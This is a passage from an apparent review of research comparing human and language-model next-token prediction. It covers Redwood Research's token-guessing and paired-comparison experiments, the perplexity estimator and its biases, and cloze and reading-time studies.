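The smaller gap is hard to interpret, and Shlegeris and colleagues leave the question open. One explanation is that players have trouble with tokens. But players may also prefer to guess complete words, in which case the filter improves their results by dropping the positions where they typed a word and the next token was a comma. Those are real errors, because predicting text includes knowing when a comma is due or a sentence is about to end. Rare proper names complicate the comparison further. They tend to be split into pieces, so the filter often excludes them, and a model trained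 on a large part of the web can estimate how common each name is much better than any player can. If the tokenizer explains most of the change, the original game understated how well people predict language, but if names explain it, the original gap was a real difference in knowledge that the filter has hidden.

The claims became more modest between the two versions. The 2022 post predicted that with more practice some people could consistently beat GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, but not substantially larger ones. The published paper acknowledges that with enough practice some people might beat GPT-2-small or even GPT-Neo-1.3B, which is about ten times the size of GPT-1. Its abstract says people are consistently worse than models "like GPT-Neo-1.3B or GPT-2-large", and Roger has since called the original results slightly overstated. The main text still says people are worse than models the size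 of GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters.

### A newer game with words

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the token game between 2023 and 2026. The closest experiment, *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023), removed the tokenizer by retraining GPT-2-small to predict whole words. It compared the model with 100 people recruited online, who could earn a bonus for doing well.

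The text came from transcripts of stories told aloud. Words appeared one at a time, each for 0.4 seconds. Roughly every 13 words, the display stopped and showed the last 10 words, and participants had 10 seconds to type the next one. Each of the five passages was 40 to 100 words long and appeared two to four times in a row. Participants knew that there would be repeats, but not where the repeats would start.

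On the first showing, people and GPT-2-small were about equally accurate. They also tended to get the same words right. For one passage, the correlation between the share of people who guessed a word correctly and the model's accuracy on it was 0.87. This fits the idea that much of the small models' lead in the token game came from making people guess tokens instead of whole words. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only five passages, Vaidya and colleagues had chosen the test words to balance common and rare ones, and the model had been retrained on other stories from the same collection, which prepared it well for the style. Goldstein and colleagues' podcast study, which also used whole words, found that GPT-2 did better than people.

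When the passage was repeated, GPT-2-small predicted it almost perfectly after a single showing, while people improved a little each time. The correlation for the same passage fell to 0.24 on the second showing and 0.05 on the third. Vaidya and colleagues traced the model's recall to attention heads, the components of a transformer that draw information from earlier words. From the sixth of the model's twelve layers onward, some heads find the previous occurrence of the current word and retrieve the word that followed it, which the model can then copy. When the researchers adjusted the sixth layer to favor recent words over distant ones, the model's accuracy on repeated passages moved closer to the human level.

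Web pages rarely repeat themselves in full, but they do repeat names, headlines and captions, and a model with this copying mechanism has an advantage at each repetition. Copying lowers the loss without requiring the model to understand the passage, and even the smallest version of GPT-2 can do it.

### Practice and champions

The best human Go players, whom DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat, had trained since childhood and come out on top of a very large field. The people who played the token game had not been trained or selected in this way. The researchers recruited whoever they could, and most of the players had never thought about tokens before. GPT-Neo-125M, by contrast, was trained only to predict tokens.

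In a study by Shlegeris and colleagues, seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours. Their accuracies were 26%, 26%, 27%, 28%, 31%, 31% and 32%. These are ordinary scores for the game, and the researchers conclude that people don't quickly get much better with practice. Luck could account for most of the differences between the seven, since a score based on 500 guesses has a standard error of about two percentage points.

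This evidence covers only the early stages of learning, since five hundred tokens is about a page of text. Each accuracy is also an average over all of a player's guesses, so a player who improved from 26% in the first half to 34% in the second would appear in the list as 30%. To see learning, we would need separate accuracies for each player's earlier and later guesses.

Players could probably learn some of what they lacked. With enough dedication, they could memorize how the tokenizer splits common endings, learn how often a comma follows a given kind of phrase, and get used to the stray text found on web pages. Facts are harder to pick up, because playing the game doesn't teach people that, for example, Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) attribute the models' lead over human readers to better long-term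 memory for what they have read and better short-term memory for the text in front of them. They note that a typical English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3, a model that Meta released in 2024, trained on as many as 15 trillion. Practice can't close a gap that large. But Llama 3 is far larger than GPT-Neo-125M, and a network with 125 million parameters doesn't retain most of its training text. Shlegeris and colleagues concede that a champion might have a chance against the smallest models, but they think even the best people would very probably lose to GPT-3.

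Because the players were untrained, the game is a weak measure of the limit of human ability, and "superhuman" is a generous word for a model that beats them. But Redwood Research was trying to work out how language models function inside, and some people thought models would become easier to understand as they approached human ability and harder again once they passed it. Untrained players are the right comparison for that purpose, because researchers who study the inside of GPT-2 aren't experts at predicting tokens either. They should expect the model to have learned patterns in text that they don't know about.

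Untrained players are also the right people to test for the puzzle about writing, because they can write a coherent page without having practiced token prediction. If good writing depended on predicting the next token well, as the game measures it, people who write well should already have had that skill when they arrived at the website.

Readers may form quick, unconscious expectations that are better than the guesses they type when a website asks for one token. Oh and Linzen review evidence that doesn't depend on reported guesses: how long people spend on each word as they read. People read predictable words faster, so reading times indirectly show what readers expect. In studies from about 2022 on, the more powerful models predicted the words of ordinary text better than reading times suggest that readers did.

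## Estimating human perplexity from paired comparisons

The guessing game recorded only each player's best guess, while language models are trained on their whole predictive distribution. To compare people with models on the task models are trained for, Shlegeris and colleagues needed people's log loss, which is calculated from the probability a person gives to the true token.

Researchers can't directly ask a person how likely the true token is, because the question would reveal the answer. Asking about every token in the vocabulary would take about 50,000 questions for a single position. In the cloze task, an older method from psychology, many people each supply the next word, and the share who supply a given word serves as its probability. But *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) points out that a limited number of participants can't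 capture fine distinctions. The problem is worse for log loss, because a word that no participant supplied would have a probability of zero and an infinite loss.

Fabien Roger, who designed and ran the experiment, had people compare two tokens at a time, building on a suggestion from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

### From comparisons to a probability

In each round, the player read the opening of a web page from OpenWebText (at most 120 tokens) and saw two candidates for the next token, the true one and one from GPT-2 small. The player then chose one of eleven percentages (1%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, then 99%) to show how likely the left candidate was compared with the right one.

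An answer of 80% means that the player considers the left candidate four times as likely as the right one. Ratios like this are enough to work out a probability, because a person's probabilities for all the tokens must add up to 1. Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The kettle is", and a person thinks "on" and "empty" are each half as likely as "boiling". If "boiling" counts as 1, the total is 2, so the person's probability for "boiling" is 1/2. In general, write y for the true token, h for the person's probabilities, and r(x, y) for the ratio h(x) ÷ h(y). Then

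h(y) = 1 ÷ Σ r(x, y)

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary, including y itself.

That sum still has about 50,000 terms, so Roger estimated it from a few of them with a technique called importance sampling. Rivals picked uniformly from the vocabulary would nearly all be absurd, and people's answers about them would reveal little. GPT-2 small therefore generated the rivals, picking each token x with the probability g(x) that it gives to x in that context. Likely tokens then turn up more often than they would in a uniform sample, and dividing each ratio by g(x) corrects for this. With n sampled rivals, the estimate is

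g(y) ÷ h(y) ≈ (1/n) × Σ [g(y) ÷ g(x)] × r(x, y)

The left side is the model's probability for the true token divided by the person's. A term on the right equals 1 when the person and the model give the rival the same probability relative to the true token.

Suppose GPT-2 small gave the true token a probability of 0.1 and generated two alternatives, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.05. A person compares each alternative with the true token, giving the first a 70% chance of being the correct one and the second a 30% chance.

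| Rival's probability in the model, g(x) | Person's answer for the rival | Ratio r(x, y) | g(y) ÷ g(x) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 70% | 70/30 = 2.33 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 30% | 30/70 = 0.43 | 2 | 0.86 |

The mean of the two terms is 0.72, so the person's inferred probability for the true token is 0.1 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.14. That is a loss of 2.85 bits, compared with 3.32 for the model. The person's loss is lower because GPT-2 small gave the first rival four times the probability of the true token, while the person judged it only 2.33 times as likely.

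Repeating this for many true tokens gives the difference between the human loss L_h and the model's loss L_G:

L_h − L_G ≈ average over true tokens of log₂(mean term)

The human loss is GPT-2 small's known loss plus the estimated difference between the two, and the human perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the human loss. Estimating the difference works better than estimating the human loss directly. Some tokens are hard for every predictor, so losses vary a great deal from token to token, but the gap between two similar predictors varies less.

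In the real game, the two answers in the table would have come from different people, because each participant saw a prompt only once, with one rival, and the rival varied between participants.

### A score that rewards honest ratios

The formula needs to know how likely each candidate is as a continuation of the text. But players also knew that one of the two candidates came from a language model, and this changes the sensible answer. Suppose that a player thinks "boiling" is twice as likely as "on", and expects GPT-2 small to generate "boiling" twice as often too. Either "boiling" is the true token and the model generated "on", or it is the other way round, and the player should consider these equally likely. The sensible answer to "Which one is real?" is then 50%, even though the player thinks one continuation is twice as likely as the other. If t stands for the true probabilities,

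P(x is the true token) = t(x)g(y) ÷ [t(x)g(y) + t(y)g(x)]

A player who thought GPT-2 small imitated web text perfectly would answer 50% every time. All the ratios would be 1, and with enough rivals the formula would give every true token a probability of 1/50,000, as if the player knew nothing about English.

Shlegeris and colleagues dealt with this by changing what players earned points for. If a player gives x a probability of p, the score is g(x) × log p when x is the true token, and g(y) × log(1 − p) when y is. In the player's eyes, the chance that x is real and the model generated y is proportional to h(x)g(y), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to h(y)g(x). The expected score is therefore proportional to

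g(x)g(y) × [h(x) log p + h(y) log(1 − p)]

The model's probabilities are now a common factor, so the best choice of p no longer depends on them or on what the player believes about GPT-2 small. The expected score is highest at p = h(x) ÷ [h(x) + h(y)], which is 2/3 for "boiling" against "on".

The website multiplied the score by 1,000 and shifted it so that an answer of 50% always earned zero. Neither change affects the best strategy, but people still had to understand that strategy, or at least trust it. A note at the top of the page told them to play as if the wrong token had come uniformly at random from all the others. But the question on each round was how confident they were that token A had appeared in the original text. Anyone who took that question literally had good reason to consider which tokens the model tended to pick, and the score was supposed to discourage this.

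Some players misread their scores. In the comments on *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, one reader who got only two points for a correct answer at 99% concludes that the token must have been obvious to the model too. But under the published formula, with natural logarithms, a score that low means that GPT-2 small gave the true token a probability of about 0.003. Another reader lost 400 points on an answer of 30% and suspected a bug, but was told that losses of this size are normal when the model gave the true token a very high probability. At a model probability of 0.8, the formula gives a loss of about 409 points.

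### The players and the result

The 54 participants were again Redwood Research staff or members of the Bountied Rationality group, and they earned $15 for about half an hour. One set of questions had 40 prompts, each from a different text, and the other had 80 prompts from only eight texts. Nineteen people finished the first set and eleven finished the second, which makes 19 × 40 + 11 × 80 = 1,640 comparisons. This equals the published total, so at most 30 of the 54 participants contributed to it. The researchers had about ten alternatives sampled from GPT-2 small for each of the 120 true tokens. If the model generated the true token, the website skipped the question and recorded a tie.

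The researchers applied the same procedure to three models: GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters), GPT-2 small (117 million), and a two-layer model with 14 million parameters that they trained on OpenWebText. People had a higher estimated perplexity than either GPT-2 model. The first version of the paper, from December 2022, also says that people were worse than the two-layer model at giving calibrated estimates. The published version replaces the two-layer model with GPT-2 small in that sentence.

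The published discussion ranks the predictors and gives some limits on the size of the gap. The 2022 post calls its human estimate inconsistent with the range of 7 to 60 converted from Shannon's bounds, and it explains why the estimate would be high, so the figure must have been above 60. The GPT-2 models' perplexities were close to those of GPT-Neo models on held-out text, where GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of about 29. Going from 29 to 60 adds about one bit per token, so the gap between people and GPT-2 small was probably at least one bit. This fits the researchers' description of the differences as much larger than half a bit. A human perplexity above 60 is also consistent with the results from Cover and King's bettors.

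The published error bars cover two standard errors and reflect only the variation among the 120 true tokens. If the loss had a standard deviation of 4 bits from token to token, two standard errors would be 0.73 bits, enough to change the perplexity by a factor of 1.7. Even these error bars may be too narrow, because 80 of the tokens came from eight texts, and a player who misjudges the subject of a text may do badly on several of its tokens.

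The researchers also checked whether a few weak players caused the result. They recalculated the perplexities 100 times, leaving out a random half of the participants each time. People still did worse than the models. The estimates for people and models both fell, as they do with this estimator when there are fewer rivals.

Another check kept only the 84 true tokens that looked like words (a space followed by letters). The conclusions stayed the same, whereas a similar filter in the guessing game had narrowed the gap considerably. The filter here was looser, since "Hay" would pass even as the first piece of "Haywood". Unfamiliar tokens should also matter less when players only choose between two tokens on the screen.

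The test pages might also have been in the models' training data. OpenAI has not released GPT-2's training data, so the researchers couldn't compare its performance on training and held-out text. They argue that memorization is unlikely to have distorted the results much, because GPT-2's perplexities were close to those of GPT-Neo on held-out text. GPT-Neo-125M's perplexity was 22.8 on training text and 29.3 (±11.2) on held-out text. Ignoring that margin of error, the difference is 0.36 bits, too small to account for a gap of a bit or more.

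### Why the estimate may be too low

Ten rivals are a small sample, and the terms in the average are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very rare ones are enormous. Suppose that a person and GPT-2 small both give the true token a probability of 0.1, but the person gives 0.5 to some other token that the model puts at 0.001. Ten sampled rivals will miss that token 99% of the time. The remaining terms then average about 0.5, so the formula estimates the person's probability for the true token as 0.2 instead of 0.1, which makes the loss one bit too low. When the other token is sampled, its term is 500 and the loss is almost six bits too high. An experiment with only 120 true tokens will usually contain too few of these rare cases to balance the others, and even with many more true tokens, the average of the logarithms would be too low.

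The error can be extreme when the person has understood something the model fails to capture. Suppose that GPT-2 small gives the true token a probability of 0.001 and a wrong one 0.9, and the person rightly gives the wrong one a 1% chance. If all the sampled rivals are that wrong token, the published formula gives the person a "probability" of 89 for the true token, because the sample doesn't include the true token. The method therefore greatly overestimates people's performance in the cases where their understanding should help them most.

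To measure the error, Shlegeris and colleagues tested the estimator on two models whose true loss they could calculate, the 14-million-parameter model and GPT-2 medium, again using GPT-2 small to generate the rivals. With about 40 rivals per prompt, the estimate was at most 0.5 bits too low. The error was largest for the 14-million-parameter model, whose true loss is 1.3 bits higher than GPT-2 small's. The error grows as the sample shrinks, and the human experiment had only about ten rivals per prompt, so the estimate for people could be more than 0.5 bits too low. GPT-2 small has no such error, because all its terms equal 1 when it is compared with itself. Correcting the error would therefore put people further behind GPT-2 small.

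### Why it may be too high

Several other errors make people look worse. One comes from the answer options, which include nothing between 1% and 10%. Suppose that a person and GPT-2 small both give the true token a probability of 0.5 and each of 50 rivals a probability of 0.01. When a rival is compared with the true token, the correct answer for the rival is about 2%. If the person always chooses 1%, the inferred probability of the true token is 0.66, but if they more cautiously choose 10%, it is 0.15. The cautious person's inferred loss is then 2.7 bits, when their true loss is 1 bit. The extra 1.7 bits don't reflect worse knowledge of English, since the person had the right probability for every token.

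Asking about more rivals would not solve this problem. Players cannot give a rival less than 1%, so even the most absurd token counts for at least 1/99 as much as the true one. Over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, these ratios add up to about 500. With unlimited comparisons, even a perfect predictor limited to the eleven options would have an inferred perplexity of about 500 or more. The experiment avoided most of this inflation because its rivals came from GPT-2 small, which rarely generates absurd tokens.

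The researchers made the comparison fairer by rounding the models' probabilities to the nearest of the eleven options people had. They then tried coarser scales, one with only 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, and another with 20%, 50% and 80%. The models' perplexities rose significantly, while people's barely changed. Some of the models' advantage therefore came from using extreme percentages accurately, and people's extreme answers seem to have carried little useful information.

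Rounding the models' answers doesn't make people better calibrated. A reader of the 2022 post who played 40 questions scored 747 points, against −55 for the two-layer model, 755 for GPT-2 small and 866 for GPT-2 medium. This reader found it harder to decide how confident to be than to tell which token was more likely, and lost the most points by confusing 1% with 10%. They expected a good forecaster with poor language skills to beat someone with outstanding language skills and average calibration. Scores from single games are very noisy, though. Another reader scored 175 in a game where the two-layer model scored 921.

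Another problem, which the paper does not list among its limitations, is the assumption that everyone shares one predictive distribution. The researchers needed this assumption because each term in the average could come from a different person, and the 2022 post calls it "dubious". People's predictions differ. For example, a reader from North Carolina is more likely than most to expect "Haywood" after the dateline Maggie Valley.

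The direction of this error follows from the formula. If many people answer honestly and the sample of rivals is large, the average of the terms converges to

g(y) × average over people of [1 ÷ h(y)]

so the inferred probability is the harmonic mean of the individual probabilities, and the harmonic mean gives most weight to the smallest. Suppose that one person gives the true token 1/2 and another gives it 1/32. Their losses are 1 bit and 5 bits, which average 3. The formula gives 1 ÷ 17, a loss of 4.1 bits. Cover and King's committee pooled its members' bets in the opposite way. With equal weights, the average of these two probabilities would be about 0.27, for a loss of only 1.9 bits.

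The human perplexity in this experiment is therefore likely to be worse than a typical participant's, even without the other errors. Leaving out random halves of the participants shows that a few consistently bad players did not cause the result, but this only partly answers the concern, because a different person may have had no idea what came next on each prompt.

These errors make the size of the gap very uncertain. The small sample makes people look better by perhaps half a bit or more, and poor calibration could make them look worse by more than one bit. The experiment supports the narrower claim in Shlegeris and colleagues that people are worse than GPT-2 small at giving calibrated estimates of how likely one token is compared with another. The broader claim that people predict worse is more convincing because the guessing game also supports it. Players in that game never had to state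 a probability, so poor calibration can't explain their low scores. Trouble with the tokenizer might explain some of those scores, but it explains the paired-comparison results much less well.

### Predictions people cannot report

Both games rely on what people can report. In the comments on the 2022 post, one reader argues that the brain predicts language well internally but players can't easily turn those predictions into percentages. The reader compares the experiment to connecting GPT-3 to a robot with a camera, having it play the game with a mouse after hardly any training, and concluding from its low score that GPT-3 predicts text badly. Others reply that with enough practice, people might learn to turn their internal predictions into answers, or that a comparison of results can be useful even if it isn't fair.

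The same reader proposes finding a model that performs as well as people at reading, writing and mathematics, and using its perplexity as the estimate for people. But this assumes that equal ability means equal perplexity, which the experiment calls into question. Another participant suggests that the assumption might be false because people may be much better than GPT-3 at the parts of prediction that matter in life, such as grasping what a writer is trying to say, and much worse at guessing which of several equivalent wordings the writer chose. If perplexity depends heavily on wording, no part of the brain needs to match GPT-3's perplexity.

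Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, would rather define human-level performance as when a judge can no longer reliably tell long generated texts from real ones. Barnett argues that if a robot learned tennis by imitating experts, people would judge it by how well it plays, not by how well it predicts an expert's next muscle movement. The researchers answer that they wanted to compare people and models on the task the models were trained on, and that a test of writing quality would measure something else.

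### Roger's reassessment

After *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted the paper, Roger added a comment to the 2022 post to explain what the reviewers' questions had revealed. Roger writes that, besides having trouble with tokens, people may have "terrible" perplexity because they aren't good at fine-grained probabilities when they compare two tokens. Roger concludes that the original results were slightly overstated, describes the experiment as a three-week project by someone who was then a very inexperienced researcher, and credits peer review with catching honest mistakes in the setup.

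Roger remains confident that people predict the next token much worse than even the smallest base models used in practice to generate text, such as StableLM-1.6B. This is a safer claim than the one in the published paper, which still ranks people below GPT-2 small, because StableLM-1.6B has about 14 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

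## Word-prediction and reading studies

Both token games involved a task people had never done before, which may explain part of their poor scores. Psychologists have studied prediction with whole words since the 1950s, and they can also measure how readers react to a word without asking them to guess it. Their experiments give some idea of which words models predict but people don't.

### The cloze task

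In 1953, Wilson Taylor introduced the cloze task as a test of how readable a text is. Many people each supply the next word, and the share who supply a given word is its cloze probability. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) describes an experiment that put each target word after three different openings. People supplied the target about 91% of the time after openings like "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear" (the target was "glasses"), 20% after openings like "She looks very different when she has to wear", and 1% after the least helpful openings.

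A cloze probability need not match anyone's own probability. Suppose every participant gives "glasses" a 40% chance and "braces" a 35% chance. The cloze probability of "glasses" is 100% if they all type the word they think most likely, but about 40% if each of them types a word at random according to their own probabilities. Some psychologists treat the answers as random draws like these, but the task has no time limit, so people can also think about what to write.

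### Guessing a podcast word by word

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, ran a cloze task on a 30-minute podcast. They divided the transcript of about 5,000 words into six segments and recruited 50 people online for each. Participants listened to the story up to the start of their segment, then typed a guess for each word in it, seeing the true word after each guess. The screen showed at most the last ten words.

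In Goldstein and colleagues' study, the average participant guessed 28% of the words correctly. Always guessing "the" would have scored 6%, and GPT-2 scored 36%. Shlegeris and colleagues cite the 28% as the accuracy of an ensemble of 50 people, but it is the average of individual scores. Goldstein and colleagues also compared GPT-2's best guess with the most common human answer at each position. Both were right on 27.6% of the words and both were wrong on 54.7%. Only the human answer was right on 9.2%, and only GPT-2's was right on 8.4%, so the most common human answer was right about 36.8% of the time overall and GPT-2 about 36.0%.

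A group of 50 people matched GPT-2, apparently the largest version, with 48 layers and about 1.6 billion parameters. The model could look back over up to 1,024 tokens, while people had to rely on memory for anything beyond the last ten words. Pooling answers helped people here, as it had helped Cover and King's bettors, because one person's lapse of attention rarely becomes the most common answer. Some of an individual's deficit must be random error of this kind. But a group also knows more than any of its members, so the result doesn't show how much of the deficit is random error.

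People and GPT-2 mostly predicted the same words well. The share of people who guessed a word correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave it, and in 49% of cases the most common human answer was also GPT-2's top prediction. Function words such as "the" and "must" made up 42% of the roughly 600 words that more than 70% of people guessed. Nouns made up 21%, and adjectives and adverbs only 4%.

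When more than 40% of people gave the same answer, it was right over 95% of the time. The share of people who give a word in a cloze test is therefore a poor estimate of its probability. Suppose half the participants agree on a word that has a 95% chance of appearing. If it appears, using their share as the probability gives a loss of 1 bit, compared with 0.07 bits for a well-calibrated predictor. Human perplexity calculated from these shares would be higher than the group's knowledge justifies.

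The researchers also recorded signals from electrodes in the brains of nine people with epilepsy, who listened to the same podcast without any instruction to predict. The signals carried information about a coming word up to 800 milliseconds before it began. When GPT-2's prediction was wrong, the signals before the word fitted the predicted word better than the one the speaker said. This is evidence that people predict words without being asked to. The recordings don't measure how accurate those predictions are, so we can't conclude from them whether people predict better than they report.

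### Missing words and short contexts

*A Comparison of Human and Statistical Language Model Performance using Missing-Word Tests* (Owens, OʼBoyle and colleagues, 1997) compares people with an n-gram model, which predicts a word from counts of short word sequences. Both were given a passage with a word removed and had to produce a ranked list of words that could fill the gap. Their performance differed only slightly, although the model could use at most half of the available context on average. People were better at predicting missing content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). The 26% that Shlegeris and colleagues cite for eight people comes from this test, in which people could also see the words after the gap.

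*A Missing-Word Test Comparison of Human and Statistical Language Model Performance* (Owens, Krüger and colleagues, 1999), a follow-up with 48 people, shows how much those later words help. Participants found 24.5% of the missing words when they saw the eight words before the gap, and 42.5% when they saw four words on each side. The eight people in the earlier study would probably have scored below 26% if they had been predicting the next word.

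The follow-up also included tests with context only before the gap, which amount to ordinary next-word prediction. These are the results for text from the *Times* and *Sunday Times*:

| Context before the missing word | People | N-gram model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 5% | 16% |
| 4 words | 13% | 17% |
| 6 words | 16.5% | 17% |
| 8 words | 19% | 17% |
| Start of the sentence | 22.5% | 17% |
| One more sentence | 25% | 17% |

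Participants who missed the word got another guess with more context, so the 25% in the last row reflects up to six guesses per word. Only the first row compares single guesses, and there the model guessed three times as many words correctly as people did. It used only counts from about 7 million words of the same newspapers. Two words of context rarely reveal what a passage is about, so general knowledge helps little. It helps more to know which words tend to follow which, and the model's counts captured this better than people's knowledge did. People caught up when they could see enough of the sentence to follow its meaning.

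### Where neural models and cloze answers differ

Neural models use far more context than an n-gram model, but their probabilities still differ from people's answers. *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* (Jacobs and McCarthy, 2020) compared three neural models with an existing set of cloze data. The models' predictions corresponded closely to the human answers, but the models gave those answers too little probability, especially when they were content words. *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) concluded that text generated by language models can't replace the cloze task.

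*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared people with the Pythia models, a family that differ mainly in size, on 3,085 unfinished sentences, each with at least 100 human answers. The version with 2.8 billion parameters matched people best, but it gave only about 25% probability to words that three quarters of people had supplied. Even that figure is too high, because the researchers counted only the first token of each word, so the probability for "wasp" included every word that began with "was".

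A model that gives people's favourite answer a low probability may still be predicting well. Psychologists wrote these sentences, so no real text shows which word should have come next. One sentence was "He hated bees and feared encountering a", and the most common human answers were "hive", "swarm" and "bee". A 160-million-parameter model's third choice was "new". People apparently assumed that the missing word ended the sentence, but a writer might well continue with "new hive", so a predictor has to give "new" some probability.

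Jacobs and Grobol also compared the predictions with counts of sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia. The counts had a correlation of 0.57 with the probabilities of a 70-million-parameter model, 0.44 with those of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and only 0.18 with the human answers. Larger models also matched the human answers better. These results are some of the most direct evidence for the surface-statistics explanation, in which small models rely heavily on local word sequences that people's guesses hardly reflect. However, the test sentences were short and artificial, and web pages may contain more phrases that people find familiar and can complete.

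### Surprisal and reading times

Reading times, like guesses, are evidence of what people expect, because readers slow down at words they find unlikely. A word's surprisal is a model's loss on that word. In the kettle example, the surprisal of "kettle" was 10 bits for predictor A.

In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word, and researchers record the time between presses. In eye-tracking studies, a camera records how long the eyes stay on each word. Researchers first predict these times from simple properties such as the word's length and position in the sentence. They then add a model's surprisal and measure how much closer the predictions come to the recorded times.

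A better fit to reading times means that the model assigns low probability to the same words that surprise readers, but it doesn't measure readers' log loss. If readers' own surprisal were exactly twice the model's at every word, the fit would still be perfect, because the calculation can use any number of milliseconds per bit. Reading times can therefore help show which words people fail to predict, but not how large the overall gap between people and models is.

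In early studies, language models that predicted the next word better also fitted human reading times better. Wilcox and colleagues (2020) reported this general pattern in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension Behavior*, with some differences between types of network. The pattern reversed when researchers tested larger models.

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) tested 17 models from three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The models were compared against self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. From smallest to largest in every family, each model predicted the text better than the one before it but fitted both sets of human data worse.

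### Names and rare words

To find out why, Oh and Schuler looked for the kinds of words on which the larger models' fit to reading times fell furthest below the smaller models'. Names stood out in every model family and in both datasets, followed by other nouns and adjectives. On these words, the largest models' surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest models', a bigger difference than on the text as a whole. For modal verbs such as "must", the difference was less than 1 bit. The larger models were much better at predicting names, nouns and adjectives, but people still slowed down at them.

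Function words contributed to the poorer fit indirectly. Suppose readers spend an extra 36 milliseconds on a name and 9 on a conjunction. A small model's surprisal is 12 bits for the name and 3 for the conjunction, so a rate of 3 milliseconds per bit explains both. A larger model's surprisal is 8 bits for the name and still 3 for the conjunction. At 3 milliseconds per bit, the predicted time for the name is 12 milliseconds too short. At 4 milliseconds per bit, it is only 4 too short, but the predicted time for the conjunction is 3 too long. The rates calculated from the real data were compromises of this kind, so the predicted reading times for many function words were too long.

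After a first name such as "Elvis", a model can easily predict "Presley". A reader could predict it too, but may still slow down because the name brings so many things to mind. Because of this effect, which Oh and Schuler mention, their data can't separate a failure to predict from the work of thinking about a familiar person.

Word frequency gives a simpler account. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, sorted the words of four reading datasets into fifths by frequency. As model size increased, the fit to reading times worsened most steeply on the rarest fifth. They also tracked the Pythia models during training. For the first 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, models of different sizes had similar surprisal, and learning about rare words improved the fit. After that, the larger models predicted rare words better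 than the smaller ones did, and the fit got worse. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) had already found the same turning point.

Oh and colleagues then limited the Pythia models to the most recent 49, 24 or 9 tokens. The larger models' predictions worsened more than the smaller models' did, so the larger models had been making more use of distant context. But even with nine tokens, the larger models predicted rare words better than the smaller ones, which suggests that they had also learned more short sequences, including names and set phrases. Oh and Linzen expect larger models to have also learned more idioms, such as "spill the beans", and more famous documents, which a model can learn almost by heart after few exposures.

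Oh and Linzen describe the evidence that memory causes the mismatch as observational and preliminary. The reading passages were not chosen to test particular facts, and nobody knows which facts the readers already knew. They propose measuring reading times on sentences about real people and places, then giving the same readers a questionnaire about those facts. In a result they cite that comes closer to such a test, training a model on some biology or physics text made it fit expert readers better, but training it on too much made the fit worse.

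### Reading and guessing disagree

Larger models match people's cloze answers better but people's reading times worse. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that adding simple counts of single words and word pairs to a model's surprisal improves reading-time predictions more when the model is better at predicting text. Yet Jacobs and Grobol found almost no relation between people's cloze answers and how common the words are.

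Jacobs and Grobol suggest that people rely more on meaning and distant context when they supply a word, and more on local statistics when they read. If this is right, people have absorbed more surface statistics than we can see from their guesses. Nair and Oh's results give this some support. GPT-2 small's surprisal predicted reading times better than cloze answers did on four of six measures. The advantage disappeared when they replaced GPT-2's full probabilities with estimates from a sample of only as many words as there had been human answers, usually between 40 and 90. It also shrank when they gave similar words such as "couch" and "sofa" the same probability, or removed rare words from the model's vocabulary.

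One explanation is that readers expect "couch" more than "sofa", even though a few dozen typed answers can't show the difference. That would support the argument, made by a commenter on Redwood's post, that people predict better than they can report. But common words are also easier to recognize, whether or not anyone predicted them, and this alone could make reading times appear to reflect small differences in probability. Nair and Oh leave the question open and call for experiments on it.

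### Where the models' advantage comes from

These studies suggest that knowledge of rare words and names explains much of the difference between large and small models. It explains less of why small models predict the next token better than people do. GPT-2 small and GPT-Neo-125M fitted reading times best in their families, so they had the least of the knowledge that makes larger models unlike readers. They still had some of it, since Oh and Schuler estimate that GPT-2 was trained on roughly 15 billion tokens, well past the point where models fit reading times best. But they outscored the people who played the next-token game without most of the facts that a 66-billion-parameter model can store.

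Local word statistics are a more likely source of small models' lead over people. An n-gram model beat people when both had two words of context, and small neural models' predictions follow word-sequence counts much more closely than human guesses do. Goldstein and colleagues' result complicates this explanation, because a much larger model only matched a group of people at predicting a spoken story. However, the transcript had no captions or page layout, and both the people and the model predicted whole words, so the model lacked two likely advantages that models have on web text.

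No study here breaks down the gap between people and a small model by type of word on the same web text. The comparisons rely mostly on best guesses or on the shape of reading times, and neither measures how many bits people lose on names, function words or punctuation. Without those figures, we can't say how much of the human log loss comes from missing knowledge and how much from trouble assigning probabilities.

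### What this means for interpretability

The idea that models get easier to understand up to human level and harder beyond it comes from a 2019 post on the views of Chris Olah, a prominent researcher in interpretability (the study of how a network computes its outputs). Shlegeris and colleagues note that small models are already past human level at the task they were trained on.

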